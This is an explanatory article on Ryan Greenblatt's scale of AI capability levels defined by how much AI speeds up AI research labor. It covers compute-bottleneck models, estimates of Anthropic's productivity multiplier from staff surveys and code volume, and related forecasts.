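# Ryan Greenblatt's AI capability levels, defined by how much AI speeds up AI research labor

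## What does it mean to say that AI multiplies AI research labor?

AI R&D labor acceleration measures an AI system's capability by how much it helps the people who build the next, more capable systems. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed it in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, which was posted in the last days of December 2024, though later writers often date it to 2025. On his scale, a "3x AI" helps an AI company as much as tripling the speed of its staff would, and a "10x AI" helps as much as a tenfold speed-up. The highest levels lie past the point where human researchers have anything left to add.

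Greenblatt wanted to solve a problem that came up in conversations about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Whether a safeguard works depends on how capable the AI is. Having an engineer read all the code an AI writes may be a decent precaution if the AI is about as able as a new graduate, but it is close to worthless if the AI can out-think the engineer. Two people arguing about that precaution need to have the same AI in mind, and the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) does not guarantee that they do. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on the subject, treats AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence as related terms for a milestone, each with a different meaning. It also notes that some people already apply "AGI" to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could do many unrelated tasks.

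The confusion matters more as the milestone gets closer. Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She defines full automation of AI R&D with a thought experiment: if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its rate of technical progress would fall by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary". Greenblatt's scale has arbitrary numbers too, but they are points on a continuous quantity, so people who care about different points can still use the same scale.

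Greenblatt worries about AIs that greatly speed up research in general. He defines his levels by AI research in particular because speeding it up could bring much more capable AIs soon afterwards.

### The definition, clause by clause

An AI gives a labor acceleration of Y if its help is as useful to an AI company for making more powerful AIs as speeding up all the company's employees by a factor of Y. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Greenblatt explained that a company at 4x would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical employees had no AI help but got four hours of work done in every hour, without burning out. He now calls nearly the same quantity "serial labor acceleration", because each person gets faster while the headcount stays the same.

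The definition can also take the form of an equation. Let P(s, A) be the rate at which a company makes its AIs more powerful when its staff work at s times normal speed with AI tools A, on a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. The labor acceleration of today's tools is the Y that solves

P(Y, baseline tools) = P(1, today's tools).

Much of the meaning sits in the conditions.

Both sides of the equation measure how useful the labor is for making more powerful AIs, not how much output it produces. An AI that builds many internal dashboards for a company raises output but may do nothing to improve the next model. Similarly, the value of writing ten times as many lines of code depends on how much those lines contribute to better AI, which could be a lot or very little.

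The imagined speed-up covers everything employees do, including meetings and thinking, so high values of Y are harder to reach than they sound. Suppose research engineers spend 40% of their week writing code, and an AI reduces that time to zero. The same work now takes 60% as long, a speed-up of about 1.7x. For a larger speed-up, the AI has to help with the remaining 60% or make possible valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

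The baseline in the 2024 post is a company whose staff have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023. ChatGPT was two months old and GPT-4 had not been released, so these employees would have a weak chatbot and some code completion. Because the baseline is fixed, a 3x AI remains a 3x AI after a better one comes out. In the 2026 version, Greenblatt moved the baseline back to no AI assistance at all or only the AIs of 2020. That should change the number little, since it seems reasonable to think that the tools of early 2023 saved researchers little time.

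The company may also spend only as much on running AIs for its staff as it pays in total salaries. A company with a payroll of $500 million can spend another $500 million on inference, the computing that a trained model uses when it works. Without some such limit, an AI's level would be hard to determine, because a system that matches a good researcher at a thousand times the salary would seem excellent or useless depending on who was paying. But if competition for researchers doubles their pay, the permitted AI budget doubles too, and an unchanged model may move up the scale.

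Greenblatt then allows a reasonable period, for example six months, for people to adapt to the AI, and assumes that they use it broadly. During this period, the developers do not fine-tune the model further or find better ways of eliciting its abilities. A model released in January gets the level it would reach in July, once staff have learned which tasks to give it and have reorganized their work around it. This prevents users' initial inexperience from lowering the AI's level. It also makes the level partly hypothetical at any company that replaces its models every few months, because hardly anyone there will still be using the January model by July.

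The definition excludes hardware research. An AI that helps a chip designer produce a better processor may well speed up AI progress eventually, but the definition does not count that help. Greenblatt calls this exclusion a pragmatic simplification, and he notes elsewhere in the post that hardware research has longer lead times. He expects the numbers to apply to other research that people can do entirely in software, if its results are as measurable as those of AI research and developers have optimized their AIs for it as much.

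### Labor is only one input

A 5x labor acceleration speeds up AI progress by less than five times. If a researcher needs a day to design an experiment and two weeks of a computing cluster to run it, working five times faster cuts the design to under two hours of an eight-hour day, but the run still takes two weeks. The researcher can use the time saved to plan more carefully, write more efficient code or learn more from old results, which speeds up research somewhat. Labor and computing power are both inputs to the production function of AI research, and Greenblatt's measure covers only labor. In his 2026 version, he says that research goes X times faster if employees speed up by X and the computing power for experiments also grows by X. This condition applies only to research, and part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which the speed of the staff does not change.

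How much the two multipliers differ is a matter of judgment. To help readers estimate the gap, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all world-class, and 50 years. Most people feel that SlowCorp would get very little done, however many chips it had, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its own year or less. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should outperform NormalCorp by at least ten times, and his best guess is about 20. He therefore expects labor to matter a great deal even with compute held fixed, but the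 20x in algorithmic progress requires workers who are 50 times faster, 50 times more numerous and better on average.

The symmetry may not hold. A company presumably balances its spending until a dollar of salary is about as useful as a dollar of chips, and away from that balance, a surplus of one input may be wasted. Cutting a wheat field's water to a hundredth greatly reduces the yield, but multiplying it by a hundred hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this comparison and reply that AI research has never stayed within a narrow range of balance. They point out that the computing power it uses grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the twelve years or so after AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and that nobody has tuned employees' thinking speed, because no company can pay for employees who think 50 times faster. I think this makes it unlikely that the benefit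 of faster staff drops off suddenly at today's speeds, but we can still only guess how strong the compute bottleneck is.

### The case against the alternatives

In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to AI capabilities, already discussed measuring the speed-up in overall AI progress directly. Greenblatt measures the speed-up in research labor instead, mainly because overall progress also depends on facts outside the AI that people disagree about. Suppose two researchers agree that an AI helps staff as much as a tenfold speed-up would. One thinks experiments are short of computing power and expects progress to become twice as fast, while the other expects it to become five times as fast. On a scale of overall progress, they would assign the AI to different levels despite agreeing about everything it can do. Greenblatt also considered counting only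 progress in algorithms, which excludes hardware growth. However, the dispute over compute bottlenecks would remain, and he saw little benefit for discussions of technical safeguards.

Greenblatt admits that labor acceleration still depends partly on outside factors. For example, an AI might help by having better ideas about which experiments to run, rather than by working faster. When compute is very scarce, extra speed helps little, so ordinary employees would have to be sped up enormously to match a modest improvement in the choice of experiments. The Y of such an AI would therefore depend on the supply of compute. The measure is least affected by outside factors for AIs that do the same work as employees, but faster.

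Anthropic's policy of July 2026 instead uses the pace of overall capabilities progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Its threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI automating the research, not to more compute or other inputs. The pace of progress is arguably the right measure for a company that has to decide when to act, because it determines how much time remains. Greenblatt's objection still holds for his own purpose, since he wanted a vocabulary for discussing what a given AI could do and which safeguards would hold against it.

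He had a different complaint about Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), the numbered tiers of the same policy. In 2024 Anthropic had not defined any level above ASL-3 and intended to define the higher ones by the safeguards they would require. Greenblatt had seen uncertainty about those future definitions cause misunderstandings. Such definitions are also circular, because if ASL-4 means "the level that needs these safeguards", nobody can use the term to ask which safeguards that level needs.

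Purely qualitative descriptions, such as "as smart as a junior engineer", do not work as definitions because people already disagree radically about how smart current systems are, and no obvious test would settle the disagreement. Greenblatt uses such descriptions to give a feel for his levels, but not to define them.

The remaining term, t-AGI, rates an AI by the longest task, measured in human working time, on which it can compete with human experts. A one-hour AGI would match experts who have an hour for each task. Greenblatt doubted that task length would be the key variable and did not want to build that assumption into the terminology. He also said he had no good sense of what the various levels would feel like, which level current AIs had reached, or how to measure an AI's level even in principle.

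The complaint about measurement was soon out of date. In March 2025 METR published time horizons for AI models, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, and by August Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was using them to judge the speed of progress. He put the doubling time of the horizon at around 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. A horizon on one suite of tasks is much narrower than t-AGI, which concerns cognitive work in general, but people could track it as a number, which they still could not do for labor acceleration. By November 2026 this advantage had shrunk, because the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Even if task performance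 were measured well, capability benchmarks might not reflect how much AI research companies have automated in practice, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They propose tracking other quantities, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

### What counts as labor?

A commenter on the post objected to the definition by raising the case of reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, using other AIs to generate training data or grade the model's attempts. The question is whether a company could have built its latest reasoning model on the same budget if its employees' brains ran twice as fast but they could not use earlier AIs for data or grading. The commenter was unsure, but thought it plausible that the whole method would fail and the company would have to use another,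 perhaps much worse, approach. In that case, the AI that helped train the first reasoning models, perhaps GPT-4.1, had already passed 2x, even though people who used it as an assistant would not have rated it that highly.

Greenblatt responded by narrowing the definition to AIs that accelerate work which employees might do or would typically do. Checking a few hundred answers that an engineer would otherwise have checked by hand counts, but grading millions of answers during a training run mostly does not, because no staff would ever have done that. He conceded that this makes the definition less precise. There is no obvious cutoff between a few hundred answers and several million, and what employees "would typically do" shifts as they get used to having AI.

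The commenter accepted the narrower version for the time being but saw that it could now fail in the opposite direction, by rating an AI too low. An AI might be mediocre at researchers' ordinary work but superb at mass-producing reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which models practice. It might rate below 2x, yet its environments might improve the next models enough to start a runaway acceleration. Greenblatt and the commenter both thought of the scale as a way to locate dangerous AIs, and it would miss this one. The commenter judged the case unlikely in the short term.

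The exchange produced two fixes. The first is to count only research engineering, meaning programming and running experiments, and measure how much more productive AI makes the engineers. Researchers could in principle do this with trials in which people do tasks with and without AI. But the number becomes less meaningful as AIs take over other parts of research, and it still doesn't account for an AI that excels at work outside the engineers' usual tasks. The second fix keeps the narrowed definition and adds an alternative condition: an AI reaches the 2x level if it doubles the labor that humans would otherwise do, or if overall AI progress runs more than 1.5 times faster because of AI. This covers the AI that mass-produces environments. It also brings back the compute bottleneck and the other outside factors that Greenblatt had designed the measure to exclude, though only for AIs that the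 labor test misses. That drawback seems acceptable for judging danger, since an AI that speeds up progress by half deserves attention whatever kind of work it does.

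## What are the capability levels, and how much faster would AI progress go at each?

Greenblatt names four levels: 3x AIs, 10x AIs, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI) and very generally superhuman AIs. He defines only the first two by the labor multiplier. TEDAI strictly beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task a person could do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs at most five times as much. Very generally superhuman AIs are much more capable than people at almost everything, but Greenblatt sets no precise threshold for them.

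*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 guesses about what each level would look like. He put three question marks after the first two task lengths.

| Level | How able the AI seems | Task length (t-AGI) | Anthropic safety level | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A junior engineer, in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires | 4 hours | Late ASL-3 or early ASL-4 | 1.6x |
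| 10x AI | A median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic | 2 days | Late ASL-4 or early ASL-5 | 3.2x |
| TEDAI | A top human expert | More than a year | ASL-5 or higher | Perhaps 15x |
| Very generally superhuman AI | No guess | No guess | No guess | No guess |

Greenblatt's 3x AI is no smarter than a weak junior hire, but it helps as much as tripling everyone's speed would because it is also very fast, very persistent and extremely knowledgeable. It is also better than a junior engineer at working out how to fix software problems, though it still sometimes does really stupid things. People work closely with it on some tasks and leave it to do longer ones alone, where it asks for help when it needs to. The 10x AI keeps the 3x AI's advantages but is still somewhat less robust than a human.

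The task lengths now look too short. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported that the model passed the thresholds for four and eight hours of expert work on every task in one set of AI research evaluations, and the 40-hour threshold on two thirds of them. But Greenblatt thought Anthropic's AIs were well short of 3x at the time. The evaluation tasks have clear goals and are scored automatically, so the comparison with t-AGI isn't exact. Still, an AI can evidently do a week of well-specified work without tripling the value of a company's staff.

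### After human labor

The multiplier is informative only while employees still do part of the work, and with TEDAI they have nothing to add. Greenblatt guessed the labor acceleration might be above 30x at that point, but the figure would depend heavily on the AI's cost and speed and on how well research can be divided among many copies. Cheaper computing could raise it without making any AI smarter. Greenblatt also thinks we understand systems beyond this point even less well, so dividing them into finer levels would not help much in a discussion of safeguards.

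When comparing TEDAI with human experts, Greenblatt lets the experts use only the AIs available in January 2023, because an expert who deferred to a modern AI would turn the test into a comparison of the AI with itself. He first required TEDAI to cost half as much as the experts. He dropped this requirement when he realized that wages would fall and computing prices would rise once such AIs existed, so an AI that was better at everything could fail the test for being too expensive.

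Greenblatt later regretted leaving out a level for full automation of AI R&D, which the scenario *AI 2027* calls the "superhuman AI researcher". This level probably comes before TEDAI. An AI company might be able to replace all its researchers with a system that is still bad at understanding video, but that system would not count as TEDAI. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt said he would expect AIs to beat humans at every job probably within a year of full automation. The missing level matters even if the gap is that short, because AI research would no longer have to wait for people once AIs reached it.

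### From labor to overall progress

To convert a labor multiplier into a speed-up of AI progress, one has to know how much of that progress comes from research. In 2024 Greenblatt assumed that two fifths came from software and the other three fifths from sources that faster researchers would not affect, namely higher spending on training runs and better hardware. For a labor multiplier Y, his formula was

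overall speed-up = 2/5 × ((Y − 1) × (1 − tax) + 1) + 3/5.

The "tax" is the fraction of the extra labor lost to the compute bottleneck. A 3x AI adds two units of labor to the original one. With a 25% tax, 1.5 of those units remain, so software progress goes 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress then goes 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6 times as fast. It would go 1.8 times as fast with no tax and 1.4 times as fast with a 50% tax.

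For a 10x AI, Greenblatt guessed that AI progress would be 3.2x as fast, which implies a tax of about 39%. He thinks the rate rises in brackets, like an income tax, because compute gets scarcer relative to labor as labor grows, so the fourth doubling of labor loses more of its value than the first. His two guesses together imply that the labor added between 3x and 10x loses about 43% of its value.

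He also thought it reasonable to start by estimating the software speed-up as the square root of the labor multiplier. This gives a much lower overall speed-up, about 1.3x for a 3x AI and 1.9x for a 10x AI, so the 3.2x in the table was optimistic by this rule.

In April 2026, in the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt used a different model:

algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

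Here labor and compute (computing power for experiments) are multiples of their original levels. If labor quadruples and compute stays the same, algorithmic progress goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt now attributed two thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so the overall speed-up is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference at the higher levels:

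| Labor multiplier | Overall speed-up, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 (his best guess) | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | about 1.25x | about 1.55x | about 1.75x |
| 4x | about 1.35x | about 1.75x | about 2.1x |
| 10x | about 1.7x | about 2.7x | about 3.7x |

Greenblatt's estimate for a 3x AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 because two changes to his model canceled out. The compute bottleneck became more severe, and the share of progress due to algorithms became larger. At 10x, the first change outweighs the second. Algorithmic progress goes about 3.5 times as fast in the new model, compared with 6.5 times in the old one, and the overall speedup falls from 3.2x to 2.7x. The 15x overall speedup for TEDAI would now take a labor multiplier of around 275, but Greenblatt offers the formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

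### How much labor would double AI progress?

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of overall progress, and estimates of the labor acceleration needed to reach it differ. With Greenblatt's constants, algorithmic progress has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3x. Greenblatt says that in the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, it takes about 8x. Anthropic's system card implies about 40x. Staff surveyed by the company put their productivity gain from Mythos at around 4x, and Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger".

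This is a big disagreement. In Greenblatt's model, 40x labor would speed up overall progress by about 5.4x. It would only double the speed of progress if the labor exponent were about 0.25, which is below the lowest value he considers. Even with an exponent of 0.3, about 21x labor would be enough to double it.

Part of the disagreement may be about what the 40x measures. Anthropic argues that productivity on individual tasks does not translate one-for-one into research progress, partly because promising ideas have to be tried at scale. If the survey measured how much faster people finish their tasks, 40x on the survey could correspond to a much smaller labor acceleration. Greenblatt considered this possibility and asked Anthropic to clarify. He also asked the company to publish its model or let a third party review it, since it was using the model to decide how worried to be.

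The figure of 3.5x sometimes given for the labor needed to double progress applies only to algorithmic progress. Overall progress would be about 1.67 times as fast, because training runs would still grow at the old rate.

### Is there a ceiling?

In the 2026 model, more labor always helps, though less and less. A stronger version of the compute objection holds that progress has a maximum speed for a given amount of compute, no matter how many researchers there are or how brilliant they are. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Economists express the idea with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

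speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is zero, this becomes a formula like Greenblatt's, with both exponents at one half. If ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much AI software progress can speed up. The research organization Epoch AI had pointed to a study of US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times its present speed. With a ρ of −0.2, the limit would be 32 times.

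The ceiling matters less for 3x and 10x AIs than for TEDAI. With ten times the labor and the same compute, the formula gives a speed-up in algorithmic progress of 2.4x if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2x if ρ is zero. With a thousand times the labor, it gives 4.9x and 32x. So people who disagree about ρ can roughly agree about how much a 10x AI would speed up algorithmic progress, but not about how much TEDAI would.

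Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and zero for AI research. Studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. A washing machine factory also has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

In a comment on Davidson's post, Greenblatt objected to measuring the ceiling from today's speed. Suppose Bob were the only person working on AI, and he had all of today's chips but thought at a tenth of a normal researcher's speed. Bob could apply the same formula and conclude that even billions of superintelligences would go only about four times faster than he does. This is absurd, because today's companies already go far faster than Bob would. The formula gives a low ceiling only if one assumes that the present balance of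 labor and compute is special.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labor can replace compute in AI research. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that there is no limit to how much extra labor could speed up research, even with fixed compute. They then assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero, which means that extra labor doesn't help unless the company can also run more of these experiments.

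The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Davidson argues against the second version: training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, and algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck.

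A company could also get around the problem by aiming for a smaller final model, so that more of its experiments are close to full size. A tentative estimate in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that making up for a thousand times less training compute would take a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might achieve. The counterargument was that some discoveries need large models. For example, nobody could have developed reasoning models or tool use through experiments on GPT-2, because it was too weak to learn either. This seems right for models as small as GPT-2, but less clearly so for a company that started from much more capable models and went only moderately smaller.

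AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* took a middle position. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times faster. The researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck but thought that so much labor could probably get significantly more out of it, for example through better experimental design. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still call the evidence on compute mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.

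### The slowest step

Another objection concerns the labor multiplier itself, before any conversion to overall AI progress. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole can go. For the engineers who spend only 40% of their week writing code, the other 60% limits the gain from faster coding. On this view, a 10x AI would have to take over at least 90% of what researchers do, including parts that need judgment and experience.

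Greenblatt replies that researchers can shift toward the work that AI speeds up most. Suppose a company's staff split their time equally between two equally good lines of research, and AI speeds up the first by 30x and the second not at all. If the company has to keep doing both in equal amounts, its research goes less than twice as fast. But if progress on one line can replace progress on the other, everyone can move to the first, and the acceleration could exceed 10x, depending on how quickly good ideas on that line run out. He thought that in practice such shifts would make about a factor of two difference. The reply works only where the two kinds of work are substitutes, and a company can't, for example, write more code instead of choosing its next training run.

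This is why critics emphasize the decisions of senior researchers, who have to think, talk to each other and wait for the results of large experiments before they commit the company to a direction. Faster engineering gives them results and better-tested ideas sooner, but the decisions take as long as before. One critic thought faster engineering might speed up labor 2x but not 10x. Greenblatt thinks most of the labor is engineering, and that people with relevant experience tend to rate fast execution as at least as important as good taste. But he partly agrees with the critics. In the interview with Patel, he called decisions about large experiments the least verifiable part of AI research and the most likely bottleneck, since a company gets only a few tries and an AI has little feedback to learn from. He expects companies to train smaller models more often, and thinks they already do this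 to some extent.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report that Greenblatt co-wrote, raises another possibility, which is that as AI takes over some tasks, researchers may keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research could then go very fast with people still at the center of it. The workshop participants also found that new evidence might not settle the dispute in advance. If AI automates another task, one side sees a step toward automating the rest, while the other sees a task that was unusually easy to specify and check. The objection no longer applies at full automation, because AIs that match people at every step and run 30 times faster also speed up the slowest step.

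### Compute and expert data

Patel raised two more doubts in the 2026 interview. First, he said that many researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022, but the method worked only after companies had much more compute. He asked why they had to wait if clever labor was enough. Greenblatt answered that the researchers would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment without bugs as soon as they thought of it. A lot of compute makes up for flawed code and badly chosen settings, and he thought very skilled labor could partly do the same.

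Patel's second doubt was about data. Companies have spent billions of dollars paying human experts to write examples and build training environments, and he suspected that this explains much of the recent progress in areas such as coding. An AI company without human researchers would still need those experts. Greenblatt estimated that companies spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on such data, and thought that having only a quarter as much expert data would make little difference. Patel objected that oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even when it is a small share of spending. Greenblatt's better argument is that training environments have improved mainly because companies know what to build and use AI to build it, and that more AI labor would speed up this work further.

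The data problem is also smaller for AI research than for most other work. An AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slow real-world experiments, as Chan and colleagues point out. A shortage of expert data might therefore delay full automation of AI R&D less than it delays TEDAI, which has to be good at everything.

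### Does the speed-up last?

All these conversions give the speed of progress at one moment and leave out diminishing returns, as new ideas get harder to find. In the interview, Greenblatt's median expectation for the first year after full automation was four or five years' worth of AI progress. Compute could not grow by five years' worth in that one year, so he estimated that five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. This fits his assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress.

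Progress keeps getting faster if the growth of AI labor outweighs diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues cite estimates, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, in which it does. If those estimates still held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

The loop is weaker before full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labor. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that this figure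 has been rising.

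## What multiplier have AI companies reached, and how is it estimated?

Researchers estimate an AI company's labor multiplier by asking employees, measuring how much code they write, or working backward from how fast the company's models improve. Nobody has measured it directly, because that would require a second company with the same staff and chips but no AI. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, for which estimates ranged from about 1.5x to 4x in spring 2026 and from about 2x to 12x by autumn. Much of the spread comes from people using "uplift" to mean different quantities.

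### Four meanings of uplift

Greenblatt distinguishes four notions in the Redwood Research post on Mythos:

| Notion | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now? |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff, with similar skills and knowledge but no AI, would leave it as well off? |
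| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Fraction of work done by AIs | How much of the work, for example lines of code, did AI do? |

The capability levels use serial labor acceleration, and the other notions tend to give higher numbers. Doubling a company's headcount helps much less than doubling everyone's speed, so a company whose AI is worth a 2x speed-up would need well over twice the staff to do as well without it.

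The question people naturally think of, how long last week's work would have taken without AI, gives inflated answers because AI changes which work they choose to do. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on difficult code that AI doesn't speed up. She spends the other 20 supervising an AI that builds charts and internal tools, which would have taken her 200 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take 220 hours, so her current work acceleration is 5.5x. But she would never have spent 200 hours on those tools. If they are worth as much to the company as 30 hours of her old work, AI has made her only 1.25 times as productive. The distortion is worse when people use AI for tasks they don't know how to do, since those could take them months without it.

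Greenblatt thought this distortion was large in practice. At the start of April 2026, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI gave engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about a 1.6x serial speed-up, but guessed that the answer to the question about current work might be 3–20x. He put the serial speed-up at 1.4x at the start of the year. He also thought AI-assisted code was generally sloppier and less well understood than code engineers wrote alone, which reduces the gain further. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he guessed, with low confidence, that the company's multiplier was 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for all labor. By his conversion formula, a 1.55x multiplier for all labor makes overall AI progress a little under 1.2 times as fast.

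The fraction of work done by AIs is even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged. Greenblatt guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a great deal for this to be true, even though good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge. But quality need not have fallen, because code can be correct and carefully reviewed and still contribute little to the next model.

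### Asking the staff

Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly rising speedups from AI. For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, the company's power users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a thread wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. The figure for Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was about 4x. By October, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the 12x came from informal emoji polls on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence. These figures don't form a proper time series, because Anthropic collected them in different ways and from different groups.

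Survey answers may also measure the wrong quantity. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the Mythos survey, not even the question. If employees were thinking of their current work, answers of 4x and even 12x fall within the 3–20x he would have expected in April, when he thought the serial figure was about 1.6x. He believed that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in some detail would put the serial figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He still considers surveys one of the best ways to estimate the multiplier for unreleased models. He would prefer that a third party run them and question people who understand the different notions of uplift, rather than an unbiased sample of staff.

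METR (2026) criticized another of Anthropic's staff surveys in its May review of the company's February risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

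That research included a randomized trial from early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real programming issues, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%. METR (2026) reports that tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown is weak evidence about the much better tools of late 2026, but the fact that people judge their own speed poorly is still a reason to distrust surveys.

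Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which biases the measured speed-up downward. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

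### Counting code

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI wrote much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to estimate serial labor acceleration, which he calls researcher uplift, from this increase. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

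His simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and talking to each other. If coding took a fraction β of their time before AI, and they now produce M times as much code but no more of anything else, then

researcher uplift = M^β.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

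This formula makes an assumption about how easily extra code can replace other work, but changing that assumption hardly affects the answer. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would shift their time away from coding, and they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The uplift would then be about 2.75x. If code can easily replace other work, they would code nearly all the time, an hour of coding would have to be only about four times as productive, and the uplift would be about 3.1x. The two results are close partly by luck, because the effect of the assumption almost cancels out when code output rises by a factor close to e², or 7.4. Data on how researchers spend their time would help to show which case is closer to the truth, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues,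 includes time allocation among its proposed metrics.

AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than work on the code that matters most. When Kwa adjusts for this, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and his central estimate is 2.5x from coding agents alone.

He sees three ways in which the true figure could be below 2x. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the increase in useful code is only 4.4x and the uplift is about 2x. Kwa doubts that the effect of verbosity is much larger than this, because code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, while the newer models did not seem much wordier.

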